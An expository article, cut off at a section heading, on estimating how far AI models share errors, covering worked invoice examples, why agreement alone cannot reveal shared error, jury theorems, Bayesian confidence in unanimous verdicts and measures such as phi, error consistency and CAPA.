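# Estimating how far AI systems share errors, from outside and in live use

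## What is being estimated, and what can an outside observer see?

Error correlation among AI systems is the degree to which one system is more likely to be wrong when another is wrong than its overall error rate implies. It matters to anyone who combines several systems, because their agreement is strong evidence only if their mistakes are largely independent. Measuring it requires a record of which system was wrong on which question, which people who see only the systems' answers don't have.

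Suppose a company has three language models check each incoming invoice, and all three label one invoice "valid". The accountant can see that the verdicts match, and she may know which firm sells each model and how each one scored on a published test. She doesn't know whether the invoice is valid, or how often the models make the same mistakes, which determines how much their agreement counts as evidence. If each model passes one bad invoice in ten and their misses are independent, all three will pass a bad invoice one time in a thousand. If they all miss the same invoices, that rises to one time in ten, and the company gains nothing by paying for the second and third models.

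AI systems sometimes all give the same wrong answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems, and on 172 of them all four gave the opposite answer to the reference data. That is 5.7% of all the questions, so the error rate on the questions on which all four agreed must be at least that high.

Each model in the invoice case is a source, meaning a system that gives an output on an item. An item is one question, document or case. Sources are usually AI models, but they can also be humans or instruments. The sources that someone compares or combines form a pool. The right answer, or label, is the answer that people take as true for the item, and it may be missing, late or mistaken. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.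 Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, audited the answer key of their benchmark and flagged 5.5% of its items as possible labelling errors.

An outside observer, like an ordinary customer, sees the sources' outputs but not their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data or internal workings. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that observers can still compare the inputs and outputs of models behind an API, an interface through which a company sells access without releasing the weights.

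### The output table and the error table

Agreement means that two or more sources give the same output, right or wrong. A shared error means that two or more sources are wrong on the same item. An invented record of two models, A and B, on 1,000 invoices shows how far apart these can be. The observer has this:

| Outputs | B: "valid" | B: "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| A: "valid" | 880 | 40 |
| A: "invalid" | 40 | 40 |

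Now suppose an auditor establishes the truth about every invoice. Of the 880 that both models passed, 55 turn out to be bad, and of the 40 that both rejected, 5 turn out to be fine. Sorting the same invoices by who was right gives a different table:

| Errors | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 860 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

Each model is wrong on 100 invoices, or 10%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 invoices, but they are both wrong on 60. Error correlation measures how much more often B errs when A does, which here is 60% of the time instead of its usual 10%.

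With only two possible outputs, a disagreement means that exactly one model is wrong, so both tables contain the same 80 disagreements. The 920 agreements consist of 860 cases where both models are right and 60 where both are wrong, but an observer can't determine that split from the output table. A high rate of agreement also doesn't by itself indicate correlated errors. Goel and colleagues observe that two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of items, because both are usually right.

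When more than two outputs are possible, two models can share an error even when they disagree. For example, both may misread the total on an invoice and return different wrong totals. How often this happens depends on the task. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so most shared errors there would look like agreement.

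Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison of four models on 46 difficult science questions, six of which all four got wrong. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose the same wrong option, each tended to repeat it when asked again.

### Why errors coincide

Some items are hard for everyone. Most readers will misread a smudged scan, and most exam candidates will choose a tempting wrong option, even if they prepared separately.

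Models may also share training data, a training method, or a base model (the general model that developers adapt into finished products). Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company on two public leaderboards, and between models with the same architecture on the leaderboard that listed architecture. But brand names are an unreliable guide to shared origins. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

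A common origin also limits what extra copies can add. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a simple model in which several AI agents extract information from the same evidence. All the agents share the noise in the evidence, which has variance σ². Each agent adds an extraction error of variance ν², and any two agents' extraction errors have correlation γ. As the number of agents grows, the information in their combined report levels off at 1/(σ² + γν²). Adding agents or varying their prompts averages away only the part of the error that the agents don't share.

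It is not always clear whether models share an error because the item is hard or because the models have a common origin. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six problems out of 198 on which a panel of models unanimously gave the same wrong answer. Two of these turned out, on inspection, not to be genuine shared errors. Each of the other four came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models had in common, such as reporting an enthalpy of formation per mole. These four could be described as tricky questions or as cases where the models had all learned the same habit.

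Errors can also coincide because one source has seen another's output. If the third model's prompt contains the first two verdicts, its "valid" may do little more than repeat them. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) describes the extreme case, in which most people blindly follow one opinion leader and the majority is no more likely to be right than that leader. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a milder effect when teams of language models debated Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of answers within teams by 93% but left the error common to each item essentially unchanged, so the teams agreed more without becoming more accurate.

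Keeping the sources apart removes only this last cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes are not necessarily statistically independent just because voters don't influence one another. Shared evidence, concepts and circumstances are enough to correlate them.

### Independent given what?

Two sources are conditionally independent given some fact if, once that fact is known, the behaviour of one gives no further information about the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a jury whose members are all more inclined to see the good in the defendant when the weather is sunny. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is innocent but doesn't know what the weather was. The observer can still learn something about the second juror's opinion from the first's, because an "innocent" from the first makes it more likely that the weather was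 sunny. If the observer also knows the weather, the first opinion adds nothing, provided the jurors have no other common influence.

The invented invoices can fit this pattern exactly. Suppose one invoice in six is a bad scan, each model gets a bad scan wrong with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and neither errs on clean scans. Each model's error rate is then 10%. Both are wrong on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the bad scans, or 60 invoices in 1,000. The errors are independent among scans of the same quality but strongly correlated over the whole pile. Two models with a common base model could produce the same four numbers on clean invoices, so even a complete error table isn't enough to identify the cause. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that similar training text, properties of the items and mistakes in the answer key would all produce the correlations they report.

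A claim that errors are independent therefore means little unless we know what is being held fixed. Two results from 2026 appear to conflict because they hold different things fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models and found that two answers from the same model to the same item had uncorrelated deviations from the model's average on that item. Kohli held fixed the right answer and a three-level grade of difficulty, based on how much human annotators disagreed, and found that the errors of nine AI judges remained strongly dependent. The set-up nearly guarantees the first result, because repeated answers from one model to one prompt are separate draws, and subtracting their average removes the error they share. Over the whole set of items, errors had a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models.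 Kohli's three grades remove much less of the shared error. In particular, they don't remove the effect of whatever makes an item hard for models but easy for people.

Another limit is that some quantities cannot be determined from the kind of data one observes, however much of it there is. A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited supply of that data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. For example, if two parcels are always weighed together, repeated weighing gives their joint weight to any precision but never the weight of either one. Assuming that they weigh the same gives both weights, but weighing them together cannot test that assumption. Without it, the data still give bounds, a range of values that fit the data, because each parcel must weigh between zero and the total.

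The output table gives the sum of the both-right and both-wrong cells, but not each cell separately, and a million more invoices would only make the sum more precise. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) argues that the same problem affects the tests that decide whether a developer may release a model. Without added assumptions, tables of unlabeled scores determine neither the tests' error rates nor the correlation between their errors. Differences in overall quality among the models can also make the tests look more correlated than their errors are.

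### What rests on independence

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Voters choose between two options, one of which is right. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their errors are independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three independent voters who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 90% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a more modest theorem that allows for problems on which the evidence misleads everybody. Under their assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are not misleading as the group grows.

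Majority votes and panels of AI judges (models that grade other models' work) rely on the same reasoning. Kohli's nine judges carried about as much information as two independent judges would, so their effective number of votes was about two. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A single judge has the same weakness, since Kim and colleagues found that it will pass a wrong answer it would have given itself.

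The case for second opinions and backup systems also relies on independent errors, though less explicitly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so asking a second model adds little. A backup is useful only when the main system fails. In the invented table, B is 90% accurate overall but right on only 40 of the 100 invoices that A gets wrong.

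Agreement between models can still be useful evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* argues that consensus across models can beat process reward models, which are trained to score the steps of a solution, and reports that all the models agreed on a wrong answer in at most 3% of problems. The size of the error correlation seems to vary a good deal with the pool of models and the task, which is a reason to estimate it rather than assume it is high or low. Without an estimate, a cautious choice is the rule in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026), under which disagreement between models queues a case for human checking, but agreement is not grounds for closing it.

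### Four states of knowledge

How well anyone can estimate error correlation depends mostly on which right answers they have. For the invoices there are four possibilities.

- The company knows all the right answers, as it would on a test set of old invoices that auditors had already settled. It can fill in the error table and compute the correlation directly.
- It knows none of them. It has the output table, and whatever assumptions it is willing to add.
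- It knows some of them, from an audit: it draws invoices at random, including ones that nobody had reason to doubt, and establishes the truth about each. A random hundred from the invented pile would contain six shared errors on average.
- It knows them only for selected items, because its own procedure decides which invoices get a closer look.

The fourth state is easy to mistake for an audit because the company again has a set of checked invoices. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) study systems of this kind, in which a human assessor judges only the items that AI agents pass forward. They assume unlimited data, so none of the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling error. Suppose staff investigate every invoice that at least one of the two models rejects. They check 120 invoices and find all 80 disagreements, along with the 5 good invoices that both models rejected.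 The other 55 shared errors are among the 880 invoices that both models passed, which nobody checks.

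## Why can agreement not reveal shared error?

An outside observer can't tell which of the agreed answers are right, so any record of outputs is compatible with many error correlations, and these can differ greatly.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no items. They agree on 900, and each is wrong on 50 of the other 100. Nobody knows how many of the 900 agreed answers are wrong. The table lists five possibilities. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two models' right-or-wrong records. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they err on exactly the same items.

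| Items on which both models are wrong | Error rate of each model | Phi | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | −0.05 | 100% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.00 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 7.0% | 0.23 | 97.8% |
| 200 | 25.0% | 0.73 | 77.8% |
| 450 | 50.0% | 0.80 | 50.0% |

Every "yes" and "no" output is the same in all five rows. The second and fourth rows differ only in the right answers to 197 of the agreed items. Any number computed from the outputs alone is therefore the same in every row, so an observer can't use it to determine which row is true.

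A short derivation gives the general relation. Let d be the rate at which the models disagree, q the rate at which both are wrong, and p the error rate of each model. (The two error rates are equal because the models split the disagreements evenly.) Each model's errors consist of the shared ones plus half of the disagreements, so p = q + d/2. Phi is the covariance of the two error records, q − p², divided by their variance, p(1 − p). Substituting q = p − d/2 gives

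phi = (p − d/2 − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p)).

The observer knows the disagreement rate d but not each model's error rate p, which can be anywhere from d/2, when the models share no errors, to 1 − d/2, when every agreed answer is wrong. At d = 0.1, the error correlation phi rises from about −0.05 at p = 0.05 to 0.8 at p = 0.5, then falls back to about −0.05 at p = 0.95. Assuming that the models do better than chance rules out values of p above one half, but leaves the range of phi unchanged. Dropping the assumption that each model is wrong in half of the disagreements makes little difference. If one model is wrong in all of them, the highest possible phi is about 0.82.

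In the even-split case, then, an observer who knows how often the models disagree also needs only p to compute phi. For the invoices in the opening example, where the models disagreed on 8% and each was wrong on 10%, phi is 0.56. Taking p from a published test score can give a badly wrong phi, because when errors are rare, a small mistake in p causes a large one in phi. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of a company's documents, and each scores 94% on a public test but only 90% on those documents. A buyer who relied on the test would calculate a phi of 0.11 and think the models nearly independent, when phi is actually 0.44.

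If the models never disagree, the formula gives a phi of 1 for every p between 0 and 1. Any errors must then be shared, but the outputs don't show whether there are any.

### Adding more sources

Chang and Zhang prove that a larger pool of models doesn't remove this limit, even though a hundred models produce much richer patterns of agreement than two. They assume that the sources' outputs reflect the truth only through a shared representation, Z. Z is some description of the item, and once we know it, the outputs give no further information about the right answer, Y. With invoices, Z might be how models that learned from similar text represent a document, say as "regular" or "irregular".

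Take any rule that turns the outputs into a single verdict, such as a majority vote. Let g(z) be the probability that the rule's verdict is "valid" for an invoice with look z, and let η(z) be the probability that such an invoice really is valid. The first depends on the models and the second on the world. The theorem has two parts:

- The rule's error rate is at least the average, over Z, of the smaller of η and 1 − η. This holds for every rule and any number of sources.
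- The distribution of the outputs doesn't depend on η. As η varies, the rule's accuracy takes every value from the average of the smaller of g and 1 − g to the average of the larger.

For any fixed look z, the verdict and the truth are independent by assumption, so the rule is right with probability gη + (1 − g)(1 − η). This is a weighted average of η and 1 − η, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, and the rule's probability of error can't fall below the smaller. Averaging over all looks proves the first part.

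For the second part, the outputs depend on Z and not directly on Y, so changing η does not change their distribution, and therefore does not change g. At a fixed z, the rule's accuracy changes linearly from 1 − g at η = 0 to g at η = 1. Setting η to whichever of 0 or 1 gives the higher accuracy at every z produces the top of the range, choosing the lower produces the bottom, and intermediate values of η produce everything in between. The argument holds for any number of sources.

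Suppose that 800 of 1,000 invoices look regular and 200 look irregular, and that the majority of a panel passes 98% of the regular-looking ones and 5% of the irregular-looking ones. If 95% of the regular-looking invoices and 10% of the irregular-looking ones are valid, the majority is right 91.8% of the time, and no rule based on appearance could be right more than 94% of the time. If fraudsters learn to imitate regular invoices, so that only 60% of the regular-looking ones are valid, the majority is right 64.9% of the time and the limit falls to 66%. The panel's verdicts have the same distribution in both cases. If η, the share of valid invoices in each group, could take any value, the majority's accuracy could be anywhere from 2.6% to 97.4%.

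We can reasonably dismiss the low end because it requires every regular-looking invoice to be bad, but that judgment relies on what we know about invoices, not on the verdicts. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers between them nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, of which human experts would accept 60%. The nominations alone fit an acceptance rate of 0% or 100% equally well, unless the reviewers err independently given a paper's quality.

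The theorem's assumption is weaker than it may sound. If we let Z be the complete document, the assumption holds for any sources that work from the document alone, so the second part of the theorem applies very widely. The first part depends more on the choice of Z. If the complete document settles whether the invoice is valid, η is always 0 or 1 and the error floor is zero. The floor is positive only when the description the sources share leaves out something relevant to the truth.

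The floor also stays fixed only if the shared representation doesn't change as sources are added. In the first version of the example, the floor is 6%, from errors on 40 regular-looking and 20 irregular-looking invoices, and adding ten more models that represent invoices the same way leaves it there. Now suppose a new source looks up the supplier's bank account and divides the 800 regular-looking invoices into 770 from known accounts, 755 of them valid, and 30 from unknown accounts, 5 of them valid. The best rule now errs on 20 of these invoices instead of 40, and the floor drops to 4%. However, the outputs alone don't show whether a new source that disagrees with the rest adds information or only new mistakes.

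Dietrich and List (2004) reached a similar result for human juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their model, the votes depend on a shared body of evidence and not directly on whether the defendant is guilty. As in Dietrich and Spiekermann's later theorem, misleading evidence limits the jury's accuracy no matter how many jurors there are. Dietrich and List add that, depending on how strict the court's standard of proof is, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

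Models can agree even when no answer is correct. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was right, yet the models' choices matched more often than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35 between some pairs. They conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule based on agreement, stated confidence or predictions of other models' answers can reliably distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. The theorem supports this, since an "output" can be anything a source returns, including a confidence score.

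A few mild assumptions may not be enough to recover error rates from labels alone. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, study annotators who make some errors when labelling medical images and similar items. They point out that reversing every right answer and adjusting the annotators' error probabilities to match leaves the observed labels unchanged. Assuming that a particular annotator is better than chance rules out the reversal, but two annotators still supply too little information. Their yes-or-no labels yield three independent numbers (how often each says yes and how often both do), but there are five unknowns: the share of items whose right answer is yes and two error probabilities for each annotator. This count assumes that the annotators err independently once the right answer is fixed, and correlated errors would add more unknowns.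 Latent-variable methods, which treat the right answer as a hidden quantity, can obtain enough information to estimate the unknowns by using more sources and further assumptions. The resulting reliabilities hold "according to this model", in the words of *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), and need not equal the sources' true accuracy.

### What outputs do establish

If each item has a single right answer, then when two sources disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least their disagreement rate, d. In the example with 1,000 items, the two models' average error rate is at least 5%. In a larger pool, all the sources that are right on an item give the same answer, so the number that are right can't exceed the size of the largest group that agrees. If five models split three to two, at least two are wrong.

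Disagreement also sets an upper limit on the correlation. With an even split, phi can be at most 1 − 2d, so models that differ on 40% of yes-or-no items can't have a phi above 0.2. Frequent disagreement can therefore rule out strongly correlated errors. When models agree often, phi is much less constrained, and at d = 0.1 it can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.8.

The outputs give no corresponding upper limit on error. Some researchers have proposed using the disagreement between two independently trained models as an estimate of their error rate. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) shows when this works. Disagreement exactly equals the error rate for a method that copies the label of the nearest training example. For methods that average out the noise in their training labels, disagreement leaves out the error that even the best possible predictor would make. In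 the paper's running example, the labels are deliberately noisy, so the best possible predictor is wrong 15% of the time. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, is wrong about 15.5% of the time. It follows from the paper's figures that two such forests, trained on separate samples, would disagree on fewer than 2% of inputs, because they share nearly all their errors.

When many answers are possible, strong agreement can prove that an answer is right, but only with extra knowledge about how errors spread. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew the same chart in eight styles and had a single model read each version. As the number of versions grows, the model's agreement with itself approaches a limit that doesn't depend on which answer is right. But suppose we know that the most common wrong answer never accounts for more than 1/L of the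 model's total probability of error. Then no wrong answer's share can exceed 1/L, so in the limit of many versions, an answer with a larger share must be right. If L is 2, agreement above one half is enough. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and no amount of agreement is enough. For the three models they tested, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%. Measuring L requires items with known answers.

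When models all agree, even an observer with an answer key may not know whether they are right. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined *MMStar*, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images, and found 134 on which every usable answer from three models was the same option but the key gave a different one. On each of these questions, either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake. The paper treats the questions only as candidates for correction, because when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the items.

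### How much confidence a unanimous answer deserves

Agreement is still evidence for someone who already believes the sources are accurate and fairly independent. That person can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, to work out how much the agreement should count.

Suppose an invoice has a 50% chance of being valid. Three models, each right 90% of the time on both valid and invalid invoices, all label it "valid". The probability that it is valid is R/(R + W), where R is the probability that all three models are right and W is the probability that all three are wrong. If their errors are independent, R is 0.9³ = 0.729 and W is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the probability that the invoice is valid is 99.9%.

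Suppose that with probability c the three models are all right or all wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. Then c equals the phi between any two of them. With c = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.8145 and W is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505, which gives 94.2%. With c = 1 the result is 90%, the same as for one model. The second and third verdicts therefore add about ten percentage points if c = 0, four if c = 0.5 and none if c = 1, so the gain depends entirely on the value of c that the observer chose beforehand.

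An observer might hope to learn c from how often the models are unanimous. This would work if the 90% accuracy were certain, because the models would be unanimous on 73% of invoices under independence and on 86.5% with c = 0.5. When the accuracy is also unknown, different pairs of values produce exactly the same outputs:

| Error rate of each model | Correlation c | How often all three agree | Probability that a unanimous answer is right |
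|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 0 | 86.5% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| 30% | 0.79 | 86.5% | 72.1% |

A unanimous verdict from a large panel can be less reliable than one from a small panel. With an error rate of 10% and c = 0.1, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 98.6% for three models, 97.6% for ten and 92.8% for thirty. Thirty independent models that are each right 90% of the time would all be right only about 4% of the time, so when thirty models agree, they are probably behaving as a single model.

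Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this effect for police line-ups. They used earlier experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses pick out an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect, then declines as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that required judges to acquit a defendant if they unanimously condemned him to death.

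The failure rate matters because it sets a limit that adding witnesses can't remove, and we can't estimate it from unanimous testimony. Gunn and colleagues assumed a rate of 1% for their calculation, and they suspect that lower rates are too optimistic.

### When agreement does track accuracy

The best reason to rely on agreement anyway is that, on many benchmarks, models that agree are usually right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models from different developers gave a unanimous answer on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. On two smaller sets of competition problems, every unanimous answer was correct. The paper also gives a formula that predicts how often the panel's most common answer will be right, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points across seven benchmarks.

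The regularity is real, but finding it requires labelled items. The formula has three inputs: the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how often a model that errs gives the same wrong answer as the others. Calculating any of them requires knowing which answers are wrong. In a further test, the formula predicted each benchmark using the third input from the other six, and it did about as well. This shows that the third input can carry over from one set of questions to another, but the test as described doesn't show the same for accuracy or error correlation.

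The results for the same four models also differ widely between benchmarks. A unanimous answer was right 76.9% of the time on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects with up to ten options per question. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of the MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the MMLU-Pro questions. *LLMs as a Jury* calls this rate the shared-error floor and acknowledges that no signal based on agreement can detect these errors. A company can't tell from the unanimous approval of its invoices whether its own shared-error rate is closer to that of MATH-500 or MMLU-Pro.

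Models are less likely to give the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem with a free-form answer than to a multiple-choice question, because there are many more possible wrong answers. Even so, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on a question from a similar mathematics benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. They also found that models' answers were positively correlated with one another on every benchmark they compared, while the correlation between the models' answers and the truth varied sharply. Agreement among repeated answers from one model is no more reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

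Using agreement as a training target can also change what agreement indicates. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own consensus answers across differently drawn versions of each chart, and its accuracy fell in all five runs. They argue that such training rewards the model for concentrating its answers, including the wrong ones, so its errors no longer scatter. By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* reports that training on the consensus of other models recovered most of the improvement from training on correct answers. Both findings required an answer key, because training on consensus can raise agreement whether or not accuracy improves.

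A benchmark result is therefore a reasonable basis for trusting agreement on new items to the extent that the models' accuracy, error correlation and spread of wrong answers are the same on those items. A different kind of invoice or an unannounced update to one of the models could change all three without changing the rate of agreement.

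## How is error correlation measured when the right answers are known?

With an answer key, it is easy to count how often two models are wrong on the same item. Judging whether that count is high is harder, because two models share some errors by chance and share more if some items are hard for every model. The measures in use differ mainly in what they compare the count with, and the choice of measure can change which of two pairs of models appears more strongly correlated.

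To compare these measures on the same data, suppose models A and B sort the 1,000 invoices from the opening example into four expense accounts, and an auditor has determined the correct account for each. As before, each model is wrong on 100 invoices, including 60 that both get wrong. Ten other models have sorted the same invoices. All ten were right on 800 "easy" invoices. On each of the 200 "hard" invoices, five models were right and the other five all chose the same wrong account.

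| | Both wrong | Both wrong, same wrong account | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy invoices | 8 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 768 |
| 200 hard invoices | 52 | 36 | 28 | 28 | 92 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 860 |

### Errors on the same item

A and B are both wrong on 60 invoices, six times the 10 that independence predicts. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls this kind of ratio the coincident-failure ratio and proposes it for testing whether one AI model can independently check code that another wrote. The ratio is easy to explain but hard to compare between pairs, because its maximum depends on how often the models err. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can reach a ratio of 10, while two that are each wrong half the time can't exceed 2.

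Phi uses the difference instead. If q is the rate at which both models are wrong, and their error rates pA and pB may differ, the earlier formula becomes

phi = (q − pA·pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) · pB(1 − pB)).

The invoices again give 0.56.

The odds ratio compares B's odds of being wrong when A is wrong with its odds of being wrong when A is right. When A is wrong, B is wrong on 60 invoices and right on 40, so the odds are 1.5. When A is right, B is wrong on 40 and right on 860, so the odds are about 0.047. Dividing the first by the second gives (60 × 860)/(40 × 40), or about 32. Independent errors give a ratio of 1. Because the ratio has no upper limit, researchers usually report its natural logarithm, here 3.5. They often add one half to each of the four counts first, so that a count of zero doesn't make the ratio zero or infinite.

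Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency, a measure for comparing image classifiers with people, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It starts from the share of items on which two sources are both right or both wrong, which is 92% for the invoices. Independent models with the same accuracies would reach 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Error consistency is the observed excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

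(0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

This equals phi because A and B have the same error rate. When the rates differ, error consistency is closer to zero than phi. For example, if one model errs on 5% of items and another errs on those same items plus another 15%, phi is 0.46 and error consistency is 0.35. *Beyond accuracy* acknowledges that the name is imprecise, since the score also counts items that both sources get right, but argues that the few errors carry most of the information when both sources are usually right.

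All these measures use only whether each system was right or wrong on each case. If A and B had chosen different wrong accounts on all 60 shared errors, none of the numbers would change.

### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement that comes from both being right. This measure produced the 99.87% figure for the Google and Writer models. For the invoices it is 42/60, or 70%. A model choosing at random among three wrong accounts would match another a third of the time. Where questions have different numbers of options, Kim and colleagues average the chance of a match over the questions. On one leaderboard this gave a baseline of only 0.127, because more than 80% of the questions had ten options.

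The restriction also discards the number of joint errors. If A and B had both been wrong on only 10 items, as independence predicts, and had chosen the same wrong account on 7 of them, the rate would still be 70%. Each pair of models also has its own set of joint errors, so two pairs can score differently because they were scored on different items.

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, to count both how often models err together and whether they give the same wrong answer. It has the same form as error consistency but compares answers instead of right-or-wrong records, and it can use the probability that a model assigns to each option:

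- Observed agreement is the average over items of Σ p1(o)·p2(o), where p1(o) and p2(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, and the sum runs over all the options.
- Chance agreement is a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) × the average of 1/(m − 1), where a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and m is the number of options for an item.
- CAPA is (observed − chance)/(1 − chance).

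An observer who sees only the final answers can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. For the invoices, observed agreement is then 0.860 + 0.042 = 0.902. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, and CAPA is 0.475. Varying the number of identical wrong answers shows how the measures differ:

| Shared errors with the same wrong account | Phi | Identical answers when both are wrong | CAPA |
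|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 0.56 | 100% | 0.571 |
| 42 of 60 | 0.56 | 70% | 0.475 |
| 0 of 60 | 0.56 | 0% | 0.250 |

CAPA stays positive in the last row because A and B are both right on 860 invoices, while independent models would both be right on 810. On items with two options and plain answers, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

Using probabilities instead of only top answers makes a difference when models are unsure. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that divide their probability between two options as 49–51 and 51–49. Their top answers conflict, although their probabilities are nearly the same. Two models at 99–1 and 51–49 have the same top answer but very different confidence. Observed agreement is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second, whereas comparing only top answers would give 0 and 1. Using probabilities also means that even two identical models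 have a CAPA below 1 unless they put all their probability on a single option.

CAPA's observed agreement term can be calculated without an answer key, but its chance agreement term requires each model's accuracy. The chance term also assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If all the models tend to choose the same wrong option, CAPA will be higher for every pair that chooses it.

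### Why hard items make independent models look correlated

Suppose two models are each wrong on 2% of the items in the easy half of a test and 40% in the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half. Each model has an overall error rate of 21%, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4.4% of items. They are actually both wrong on 8.0%, the average of 0.04% in the easy half and 16% in the hard half. Phi is 0.22 and the odds ratio is 3.1 only because the halves differ in difficulty, the same effect as with the bad scans described earlier.

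Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general rule at NASA. They were studying N-version programming, in which programmers separately write several versions of the same program and the system acts on the majority output. Let θ(x) be the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. If we draw two programs at random from this population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

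P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average failure rate. In the example, θ is 0.19 above or below its average of 0.21, so its variance is 0.0361. This is exactly the gap between the 8.02% of items on which both models err and the 4.41% predicted by independence. For such pairs, phi is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p).

Since a variance can't be negative, programs drawn this way fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input that comes up in use is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee stress that drawing the programs independently doesn't make their failures independent.

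The result changes if different items are hard for the two sources. In the general case, Ghanem gives each source its own difficulty function, and the covariance of the two functions, which can be negative, replaces the variance of θ. If the half of the items that is hard for one model is easy for the other, both are wrong on only 0.8% of items and phi is −0.22. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

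### Knight and Leveson's experiment

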